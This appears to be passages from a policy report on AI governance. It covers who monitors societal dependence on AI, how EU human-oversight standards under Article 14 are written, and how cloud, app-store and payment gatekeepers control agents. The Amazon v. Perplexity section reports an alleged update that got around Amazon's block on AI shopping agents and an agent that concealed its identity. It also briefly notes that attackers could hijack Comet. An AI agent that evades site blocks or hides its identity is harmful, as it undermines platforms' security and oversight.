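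In October the FSB published twelve recommended AI practices for individual financial institutions. According to PYMNTS, it told them to also consider the risks of not adopting AI, such as falling behind competitors. That may be sound advice for each bank, but it adds to the competitive pressure that increases dependence on AI. The FSB's monitoring report left out AI's longer-term effects on market structure and the wider economy because their consequences for financial stability were unclear.

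### Statistical offices and the International AI Safety Report

National statistical offices come closest to measuring the whole economy. In Britain, the law requires the statistics authority to promote "official statistics that serve the public good", a phrase that could cover nearly any subject. The Office for National Statistics can compel businesses to answer some surveys, but the survey in which it has asked about AI is voluntary. The EU requires its members to supply yearly data on how businesses use digital technology, which has included AI.

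An office needs no new powers to ask a firm how many trainees it employs or how long it could work without its AI supplier. However, confidentiality rules would stop the office from naming firms or suppliers in its results, and it has no authority over either.

The *International AI Safety Report* exists to promote "a shared international understanding of risks from advanced AI". Its 2025 edition used "systemic risks" to mean broader harms to society that go beyond the capabilities of individual models, and noted that the AI Act uses the term differently. The report's scope therefore includes cumulative dependence, but its writers summarise existing research, collect no figures of their own and do not recommend policies.

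### The duties compared

| Institution | Duty | Data it may demand | Is the total in scope? | Power to act on a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Monitor unforeseen risks from general-purpose models | Documents and model access from developers | Only the part these models cause | Can ask developers to change or withdraw a model, with fines for refusal |
| Scientific Panel | Alert the AI Office to systemic risks | Developers' documents, through the AI Office | Only what fits the AI Act's definition | Can issue formal alerts |
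| Advisory Forum | Advise the Commission and the AI Board | None | Only if it takes up the subject | Advice |
| UK AI Security Institute | Understand the risks of advanced AI | None without agreement | Allowed, not required | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test commercial AI with industry | None without agreement | No | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate federal policy | No power announced | Several sectors, but dependence is not a named topic | Recommendations to the president |
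| Financial Stability Board | Assess weaknesses in global finance | None, its members cooperate | Finance only | Non-binding recommendations |
| European Systemic Risk Board | Oversee the EU's financial system as a whole | Mostly combined figures from supervisors | Finance only | Recommendations that authorities must follow or explain why not |
| Bank of England | Identify, monitor and reduce systemic risks | Data from financial firms | Finance only | Can direct financial regulators on some matters |
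| National statistical offices | Produce official statistics | Answers from businesses, sometimes compulsory | Possible, if they ask the right questions | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise research on advanced AI | None | Discussed but not measured | None |

None of these institutions has to measure society's overall dependence on AI. Statistical offices could measure it most fully, but they have the least power to act on the results. In finance, the duty to monitor overall dependence comes with some power to act, but it covers only that sector.

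### Whether statistics and research are enough

One can reasonably argue that no new monitor is needed. Statistical offices already have large samples, legal safeguards and a reputation for independence. Academic researchers can study dependence in more depth, as He and colleagues did when they traced how code review declined at one software company. A new agency would cost money, add paperwork for firms, and have to define dependence before anyone knew which definition was useful.

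This argument is more convincing about collecting data than about what happens afterwards. Researchers study the companies that let them in, and a company whose staff have lost their skills has little reason to admit them. Statistical offices face many competing demands for survey questions, and the Census Bureau's change of wording in 2025 interrupted the best American data series on AI use. More importantly, no one has to respond to the results. Inflation figures change policy because a central bank has a legal duty to control inflation. For a fall in the number of people who can read medical scans to change policy, some institution would need a similar duty.

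Institutions also neglect slow problems when resources are short. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions move analysts and money to visible crises until nobody is left to study long-term dangers, and he proposes protected budgets for prevention. He simulated hypothetical future governments, so his projections are weak evidence about existing ones. But the pattern was easy to see in 2026, when the AI Office and the Justice Department were mainly concerned with security incidents and misuse, and cyberattacks came first in Bailey's letter.

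Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, recommend "sustained monitoring and early adjustment" where effects build up over time, as they see happening in employment and education. Their assessment of 24 countries instead measures whether each has arrangements such as safety testing and incident reporting. A country could do well on all 22 indicators without knowing how many of its radiologists could work without AI.

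Climate policy offers a model that would not require a large agency. Like dependence on AI, greenhouse gas emissions come from many sources that are harmless individually. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set up a small committee of experts that reports to Parliament every year on progress in cutting emissions, and the government must publish a response. A committee on AI dependence could use existing statistics, and ministers would have to answer it in public. However, the climate committee can compare emissions with a legal target, and nobody has proposed a defensible target for how much of a country's work people should still do.

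Some of the groups behind the open letter want an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada proposed. Its name echoes that of the Financial Stability Board (FSB). If it also had the FSB's powers, it could gather evidence from many countries but could not require any of them to act.

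## What the records of standards bodies show about human-oversight rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee each high-risk AI system, but no country has set a target for how much of its work people should still do. The Act leaves much of the article's practical meaning to technical standards, which private organisations write.

### What Article 14 leaves open

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The provider can build the measures into the product or tell the deployer to put them in place.

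The Article gives a number only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. For hiring, credit or medical scans, the Article does not specify how many people must check the output, how much experience they need, or what share of errors they should catch.

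Suppose a standard filled this gap by requiring overseers to catch at least 80% of planted errors. With 20 planted errors, overseers who catch 70% on average would pass about 24% of the time by luck. With 100, they would pass about 2% of the time. The result would also depend on who took the test, since in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than beginners. Whoever chooses the threshold, the number of planted errors and the participants would therefore decide how strict Article 14 is.

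### From a request to a legal presumption

Since 1985 the EU has kept many of its product laws short and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. In 2023, before the AI Act had passed, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for it. The Commission replaced that request in 2025. The two organisations had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The table shows the steps a standard goes through, as the Commission described them to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

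| Step | Who decides | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission | The request |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21, whom national standards bodies appoint | Newsletters and summaries, but no minutes, working drafts or list of employers |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies, which collect comments | The draft |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | The adopted standard, usually for a price |
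| Assessment and citation | The Commission | The decision in the Official Journal |
| Objection after citation | The Commission, if a member state or the European Parliament objects | The decision |

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened the approval process for delayed AI standards by letting a draft skip the formal vote if national bodies had supported it at the enquiry stage.

Once a standard is cited, the law presumes that a provider following it meets the matching duty (the "presumption of conformity"). Providers may ignore the standard, but must then show compliance another way. Following standards matters more for some biometric systems, because a provider that applies harmonised standards in full may assess itself, while one that does not must pay an outside body to do the assessment. Article 82 still lets authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but puts people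 at risk.

The Commission makes the final decision on every standard, but it depends on the committee, JTC 21, to write it. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers there, and they may advise but not vote or draft. If the Commission rejects a finished text, it has no standard until somebody writes another. Its position resembles that of the manager in Aghion and Tirole's model, who approves a subordinate's proposal because she has no good alternative.

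### One cited standard, and none yet on oversight

The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers quality management, and following it gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). That article covers how a provider runs its own organisation, including its written procedures for design, testing, data and incident reports. A company could follow all of them and still sell a medical scan reader whose display leads doctors to accept wrong answers.

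JTC 21 has been working on human oversight in a separate draft, prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency. The draft had not been cited in the Official Journal when EN 18286 became the first standard to be cited there. Until it is, no provider can gain a presumption of conformity with Article 14. Working drafts are not public. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation publishes to make the committee's work more accessible, states that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body.

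The Commission's own rules still indicate what the draft can contain. The 2023 request asked for measures that let users understand, monitor, interpret, assess and influence a system's operation. To decide whether to cite a standard, the Commission uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's "competence or resources". A stop function, a log and an on-screen warning easily fit these criteria, but a minimum number of trained readers does not.

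The last criterion cannot be absolute, because EN 18286 is entirely about how a provider organises itself. But Article 17 calls for that, whereas Article 14 is about design. The deployer's duty to choose competent overseers and support them is in Article 26, which falls outside the European Commission's request because the request covers only Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43. The likely result is a detailed standard for the screen a radiologist uses, but none for how the hospital chooses and supports the radiologist.

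### How late standards postponed the law

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish the standards for the EU AI Act by August 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the requirements' level of detail, the standards' scope and how they fitted together. In April, the two bodies told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026. As of May 2026, the full set was not expected until late that year, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026), while the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August.

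A provider could have been legally required to meet Article 14 without a standard, but companies and the authorities checking them would have had to guess what "effective" meant. Legislators accepted this argument and postponed the duties. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026) reports that the amendment lists delayed standards among the causes of a likely rise in costs that the original date did not justify. The amendment came into force six days before that date.

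The Commission's first proposal, in November 2025, would have tied the law to the standards even more closely. The duties for listed uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and those for products after twelve months, with the present dates as a final limit. A slow committee could therefore have delayed the law until those dates, and some companies that would have benefited had employees on the committee. There is no evidence that anyone slowed the work on purpose, and legislators removed the incentive to do so by choosing fixed dates.

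The Commission could also act without the committee, because Article 41 of the AI Act allows it to write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026, it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, although it might publish guidance to fill the gaps. It valued the consensus behind standards and wanted to keep supporting JTC 21. That choice is defensible, but it means the delay was partly the Commission's own decision.

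### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. Euronews (2025) reported that civil society had 9% of the members and that the committee included four people each from Microsoft and IBM, two from Amazon and at least three from Google. Those four companies together had about as many members as all of civil society.

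The Commission gave the Ombudsman a very different account. It cited a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group began in March 2025, and said that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ partly because they use different categories. A self-employed consultant whose main client is a software company could be a "consultant" in one and an "independent" in the other. The questionnaire's results also depend on who answered it. Outsiders cannot resolve the difference, because the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part or whom they work for. The Commission holds no official statistics.

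The number of members may also be a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that hosted the quality management standard, and the trade unions lead the inclusiveness group. ANEC, a consumer organisation, has experts in all the working groups. But a seat is only useful to someone who has time for the work. The average European standard takes about six years, so an expert who gave it one day a week for 46 weeks a year would spend 276 days on it, more than a full working year. A large developer can treat that as an ordinary business expense, whereas a patients' association might have to give up other work.

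The EU partly funds groups that represent the public in standard-setting. On average, it gives ANEC 1.37 million euros a year, the environmental coalition ECOS 833,000 and the trade unions 366,000, while Small Business Standards receives 1.65 million. These sums pay for work on standards in every industry, from toys to building materials. The Commission says the grants offset most of the groups' costs, but acknowledges that they still struggle with the length and expense of the process and a shortage of people who understand standardisation.

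### Two rulings on what a standard is

In October 2016 the EU Court of Justice held that it could interpret harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law once the Commission has cited them. It relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, including the "detailed monitoring" of the standards organisations. The case began when the floors of a youth centre in Dublin cracked because the stone under them contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder, James Elliott Construction, sued the supplier, and Ireland's Supreme Court referred the question because a harmonised standard covered the stone. The EU Court also held that the presumption of conformity did not decide whether the supplier had met its contract.

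If a provider and an authority disagree about a future oversight standard, the Court of Justice can interpret the text, but it could not use that power to add a requirement the committee left out.

In the second case, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright, and a lower EU court agreed in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in March 2024. It held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they form part of EU law and people must be able to read them (Euronews, 2024).

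The two rulings have little effect on the drafting stage. A hospital worker could read the finished rule on human oversight, but only after the experts had decided how much evidence of oversight a provider must produce.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was letting private organisations write EU law in secret. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open up minutes and working documents. It also wanted a better balance of interests on the committee. Teresa Anjinho (2025), the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and sent the Commission a list of questions.

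The Commission replied in February 2026 that the standards organisations are private bodies with their own rules. It said that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the 2024 ruling does not apply to it, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the organisations' commercial interests. It also declined to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying those rules would exclude everyone who works for a provider of AI systems.

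The argument about conflicts of interest is sound, but it is not a reason to leave affiliations unpublished. An engineer from Microsoft would be just as useful to the committee if her employer were public. The Commission also told the complainant in 2025 that it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations, which is hard to reconcile with its claim to monitor the process closely.

In April, Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified the Commission's monitoring but not settled the question of transparency. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the Court has ruled only on finished standards, not on minutes or lists of participants. This seems a more accurate reading of the 2024 judgment than the Commission's. Even if a court agreed with her, the EU's access law covers only documents that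 an EU institution holds, and the Commission says it does not receive the minutes directly. Either the standards organisations would have to publish them or the Commission would have to start collecting them.

On 27 November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure that the standards organisations act on this, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot enforce her requests, so the result depends on whether the Commission is willing to press two organisations it relies on for the remaining standards.

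On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation. Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) says it would cut the average time to produce a standard from about six years to four and make certain standards free to read. Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026) adds that it would impose new transparency requirements and strengthen the duty to involve civil society, academics and public authorities. The proposal would also let companies use some intermediate results to demonstrate conformity before a standard is finished. If legislators accept that part, the Commission will find it harder to argue that unfinished texts have no legal effect and can stay private. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal.

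### Voluntary standards on oversight and agents

The international bodies ISO and IEC write standards that are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Their joint committee on AI has been preparing ISO/IEC 42105, a guidance document on human oversight. ISO guidance contains recommendations rather than requirements, so a company cannot be certified against it. An earlier technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200 of 2024, covers a narrower problem, the controllability of automated AI systems. It addresses whether an operator can observe the system's state, how control passes from the machine to a person, and what resources that transfer takes. This is useful when an AI system that reads medical scans fails during a shift, but only if someone working that shift can read the scans.

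The EU does not automatically accept international standards. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, the widely used standard for managing AI in an organisation, as a way to meet Article 17 of the AI Act, but rejected it because of "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk. Organisations using the ISO standard mostly consider what could affect their own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

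In the United States, the main reference is the AI Risk Management Framework, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, asks organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight and for keeping operators proficient. The proficiency provision comes closer to addressing the loss of skills than anything in Article 14, but each organisation sets its own level of proficiency. In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative on standards for agents, in which it expects industry to take the lead. The initiative concentrates on security, identification and interoperability. Agents that meet such standards would be easier to trace and harder to hijack, but the initiative does not cover how much work people should give them.

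Voluntary documents can gain legal force indirectly. A Texas AI law in force since January 2026, for example, gives a company a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's framework. This works somewhat like the presumption of conformity, except that the state did not request the framework and has no procedure for rejecting a bad revision.

### The case for leaving it to experts

The Commission's first argument for expert committees is that turning a legal duty into a specification takes people who have built such systems. Many of these people work for the companies that the rules will bind. Those companies are also the main users of the standard, and a standard that none of them could apply would protect nobody. National bodies vote on the text, anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and the Commission can refuse the outcome. If officials wrote the rules alone, the result might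 be clearer but much less workable.

Critics accept that the experts are competent but doubt that the questions are technical. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued that the AI Act in effect delegates political decisions to standards bodies. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, asks legislators to exclude some subjects from standardisation, such as the definition of ethical values and fundamental rights.

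Human-oversight rules raise both technical questions and questions about who bears a risk. How quickly a stop button must work and what a log must record are matters for engineers. Whether a doctor may miss one in five cancers planted as a test is a decision about risk, and patients have as much claim to a say in it as developers do. It would be sensible for legislators or the Commission to set the minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and for the committee to design a test that measures that share reliably. The Commission could set the minimum through common specifications, but it has preferred not to use them.

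### Dependence beyond the single system

A few standards documents cover risks beyond a single product. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, guides organisations in assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and society. NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI warns that faults in a foundation model, a general model on which others build, can pass to the systems that depend on it, making the model a single point of failure. Both documents ask each organisation to examine its own use of AI, and neither explains how forty hospitals could find out that they all rely on the same model, or that together they have stopped training people to read scans.

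JTC 21 would have no basis for adding this to the oversight standard, because Article 14 concerns the risks of the system the provider is selling. Every AI scan reader in the region could meet the finished standard, with a clear display and a working stop button, even after everyone able to use them properly had retired.

Standards bodies could be more useful in measuring dependence than in limiting it. A common standard could replace the inconsistent definitions that make it hard for financial authorities to compare banks. It could specify what counts as reliance on a supplier, how to count the people training for work that AI now does, and how to test how long an organisation could manage without its system. Engineers and statisticians routinely write such definitions, and agreeing on them would not require the committee to decide how much dependence is too much. The Commission could ask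 for such a standard, but its AI request does not include one.

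## What access disputes show about cloud platforms, app stores and payment networks

An AI agent can meet every legal standard and still be unable to work, because private companies control the services it depends on. It runs on a cloud company's computers, often uses another company's model, and may also need a place in an app store, access to websites and a way to pay. A company whose permission it needs for any of these is a gatekeeper. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave infrastructure firms fairly little responsibility for AI risks, but these firms can stop an agent within hours.

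### The permissions an agent needs

| What the agent needs | Rule that applies | Who writes it | Where to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud contract and acceptable-use policy | Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google | The cloud company, then a court or arbitrator |
| An AI model | Supply contract and usage terms | The model's developer | The developer, then a court or arbitrator |
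| A place in an app store | App review rules | Apple and Google | The store's own appeal process, then a court or competition authority |
| Entry to a website | Terms of use and technical blocks | The site's owner, often with a network company's tools | The owner, then a court |
| A recognised identity | A text label or a digital signature | Websites and network companies | Whoever keeps the list of recognised agents |
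| A way to pay | Card-network rules | Visa, Mastercard and other networks | The network for the agent's maker, the bank for the customer |

In most access disputes, the company that wrote the rule also hears the first appeal, and a court may act too late to help. In January 2021, Amazon's cloud business stopped hosting the social network Parler, saying it had failed to remove violent posts. Parler sued, and within two weeks a federal judge refused to make Amazon restore the service. Parler returned with another host about a month after the shutdown, so a provider's power to cut off a customer also depends on how easily the customer can switch.

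### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on agents and websites concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the customer's own browser exchanges data with Amazon.

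In late 2024, Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to keep its shopping agents away. Perplexity agreed, but resumed sending them when it released its Comet browser, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. Its complaint alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around the barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity had also declined to give Comet's assistant its own user-agent string, the text a browser uses to identify itself to websites, so Amazon could not easily tell the assistant from a person.

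In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity that this concealment interfered with its management of security risks, and cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet to steal data. Perplexity called the demand bullying. It told Insurance Journal (2025) that customers' login details stayed on their own devices and that Amazon was more interested in showing customers adverts. Amazon also had its own products to protect, including the shopping assistant Rufus and Buy For Me, a tool that buys from other brands for customers.

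Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. The federal act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and some victims can sue. Perplexity's customers had authorised its assistant, but Amazon had not. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) favoured Amazon, because the appeals court held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop.

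On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney relied on that case in granting a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. She ordered it to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) raised the counterargument that a website's terms perhaps should not override a customer's decision to let an agent use her account. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order on the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

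On 4 August the appeals court set the injunction aside because it found Amazon unlikely to win under either law. Both laws concern a person or company that gains access to a computer, and the judges concluded that the customer had done so, with the assistant's help. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes narrowly. Under Amazon's reading, ordinary customers might face prosecution for using an AI browser.

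The ruling covers only the product before the judges. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* lists facts that might lead to a different result, such as a developer whose own servers connect to the site, or an agent that acts without a specific instruction. Amazon asked the court on 18 August to rehear the case with more judges (FindLaw, 2026), and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

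The case then returned to the lower court. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law instead of hacking law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). By 1 December, a judge had dismissed some of the claims but let Amazon pursue those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). More than a year after Amazon sued, no court had made a final decision on whether Perplexity's agent may shop on Amazon.

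### What websites can still do

The appeals court added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Such terms can be effective. In an earlier dispute, the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the data company hiQ's copying of public LinkedIn profiles as hacking, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

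A contract most clearly binds the customer who accepted it, though, and few shops want to sue their customers. Technical blocks avoid this problem. Meta released a personal agent called Muse in September 2026 and declined Amazon's request to keep it off the site. On the evening of 20 September, without needing a court order, Amazon began showing Muse users a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking its terms.

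Amazon compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's choice not to take part. It objected that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to store login details, and bypassed the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta had said that Muse could use passwords without seeing them. The objection about login details concerns security, but the objection about personalised pages is at least partly commercial, because those pages help Amazon sell.

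Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. But TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* points out that Amazon allows no outside shopping agents, so obeying the rule would only make an agent easier to block. A disclosure rule works better if some of the agents that follow it are allowed in. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* suggests combining disclosure with agreed limits on what an agent may buy, how fast it may send requests and what data it may see.

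Websites also block crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk. Many list unwanted crawlers in a public file called robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore. Amazon added six AI crawlers to its file in August 2025, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025), and later added the one ChatGPT uses to fetch live pages for users.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, can enforce such a choice by refusing the crawler's requests. Since July 2025 it has blocked AI crawlers by default on websites that newly join its network, though owners can choose to allow them. Over a million customers had already turned on such blocking, so Cloudflare, like Anthropic with auto mode, made a popular option the default. A crawler's operator can ask Cloudflare to recognise it as a verified bot, but Cloudflare decides. In August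 2025 it removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots after accusing the company of disguising its crawlers, an accusation Perplexity disputed.

### How an agent pays

In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce, both programmes for payments made by AI agents. For example, a customer might ask an agent to buy headphones for no more than 150 dollars.

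1. The agent's maker registers with the card network, which checks the agent before it can pay.
2. The customer links her card, and her bank confirms that the card is hers. The network gives the agent a token, a substitute card number tied to that agent, so a thief who copied it could not easily use it elsewhere.
3. The customer sets the 150-dollar limit, and may add other conditions, such as the type of shop.
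4. The agent sends the token to the shop, and the network and the bank check the payment against the customer's conditions before approving it.

In October 2025 Visa added a method, developed with Cloudflare, that lets agents digitally sign their requests. Shops can then tell registered agents from hostile bots more reliably than with a text label, which anyone can copy.

If the customer disputes the charge, the outcome depends mainly on ordinary card rules. American law limits her liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to 50 dollars, so if a thief used the token, most of the loss would fall on the bank or the shop. If the agent bought the wrong headphones for 140 dollars, she would probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy or on whatever the agent's maker had promised, because she had authorised the agent to buy, the price was within her limit, and the shop delivered what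 the agent ordered. The record of her instructions may help show what she asked for, but it does not by itself oblige anyone else to pay.

An online store can block an AI agent even if the agent has a way to pay. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* reports that Amazon blocked Muse, which pays with single-use cards from Link, a service of the payments company Stripe.

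### What app stores allow

Apple reviews every app before it can appear in the App Store. Since November 2025, its guidelines have required apps to disclose when they share personal data with another company's AI and to get the user's explicit permission first. Apps that offer chatbots must filter objectionable material and let users report it. Apple also forbids apps to download code that changes their features. That rule is older than AI agents, but it affects agents that write software. Apple reportedly used it in early 2026 to hold back updates to apps that build other apps. Developers can appeal to the App Review Board, which is part of Apple.

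Google requires apps on its Play store that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results. It also restricts use of Android's accessibility interface, which lets one app read the screen and press buttons in others. Google built this interface mainly for people with disabilities, and a late-2025 policy change barred apps from using it to plan and carry out actions on their own. An outside developer's agent therefore has trouble operating other apps, while Google can build the same ability into Android itself. The restriction protects users from malicious apps, but it also gives Google an advantage.

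### OpenAI and the coding tool Cursor

Model developers can cut off supply too. Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, lets its users choose among several companies' models. In August 2026 SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor's maker for 60 billion dollars in shares. Two weeks later OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end Cursor's contract, and proposed a shut-off date of 12 November. According to Shah and Kalia, the contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for, which came to 76 days.

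OpenAI said it made the decision because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, since other companies of SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, had broken contracts. It had some grounds for concern, as AI Central's *Access Revoked* reports that Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had used OpenAI's models to generate training data. But OpenAI also sells a competing coding tool, Codex, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concluded that the withdrawal "turns model access into a competitive instrument". Either motive could explain the decision, so the decision alone doesn't show which mattered more.

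According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had trusted OpenAI's platform as "neutral infrastructure". He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Developers could keep using them in Cursor with their own OpenAI accounts or through a cloud service. On the same day, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, though it has made decisions similar to OpenAI's. In 2025 it restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to its models amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf.

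The dispute shifted some dependence from one supplier to another without reducing how much coding people delegated to AI. It also shows how quickly a supplier can change the terms for businesses that rely on it. Cursor could switch models within 76 days, but a hospital that lost its scan-reading software with the same notice could not train a radiologist in that time.

### A lever aimed at other problems

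These companies can change what agents do faster than any regulator can, and can usually enforce the change without a court. A cloud company could require medical software to keep a manual mode, or an app store could refuse teaching apps that never let pupils work alone. But their current rules mainly address fraud, security, privacy and their own market position.

A spending limit protects one customer from one agent. If ten million customers each let an agent spend up to 200 dollars a month, the card network could approve 2 billion dollars a month without anyone exceeding a limit. Spending on this scale might be a convenience or the start of a serious dependence, and the payment data would look the same either way.

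Gatekeepers can see some activity broadly. A card network can count purchases by registered agents across thousands of shops, which no single shop can do. Gatekeepers see much less about work and skills. A cloud company that hosted the scan-reading software for all forty hospitals might see only one customer, the software company, with a rising computing bill. It would not know that the hospitals had stopped hiring juniors. Blocking an agent can also slow dependence by accident. Amazon's block on Muse keeps some customers choosing products themselves, but that effect would be lost if Amazon steered them to Rufus.

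### Where competition law limits gatekeepers

American companies may generally choose whom they deal with. A company with monopoly power can break antitrust law by refusing to deal with a rival, but the Supreme Court has kept this exception narrow. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), it upheld a verdict against a ski company that ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival. OpenAI also ended a profitable relationship, but Cursor's 5% figure suggests that OpenAI lacked that kind of power over Cursor. Amazon may be more exposed to antitrust claims. Perplexity argued on appeal that Amazon's ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. New Jersey's attorney general has filed a separate antitrust suit against Amazon, according to Retail Insight Network.

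The European Union gives gatekeepers less freedom. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Google, which had refused to let another company's app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, Google's software for car screens. The court held that a dominant company may break the law by keeping a rival's app off a platform it opened to outside developers, even if the rival could survive without the platform. The company can still refuse access that would endanger the platform's security. That exception matters for agents because prompt injection is a security risk.

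The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further for large platforms the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, a narrower use of the word. They include Apple's and Google's app stores and Amazon's marketplace. Apple must allow rival app stores on iPhones in the EU. Designated companies must also give customers, and anyone a customer authorises, continuous access to the data the customer generates. An agent could perhaps use this right to read someone's order history, but the act does not expressly require a shop to let the agent place orders.

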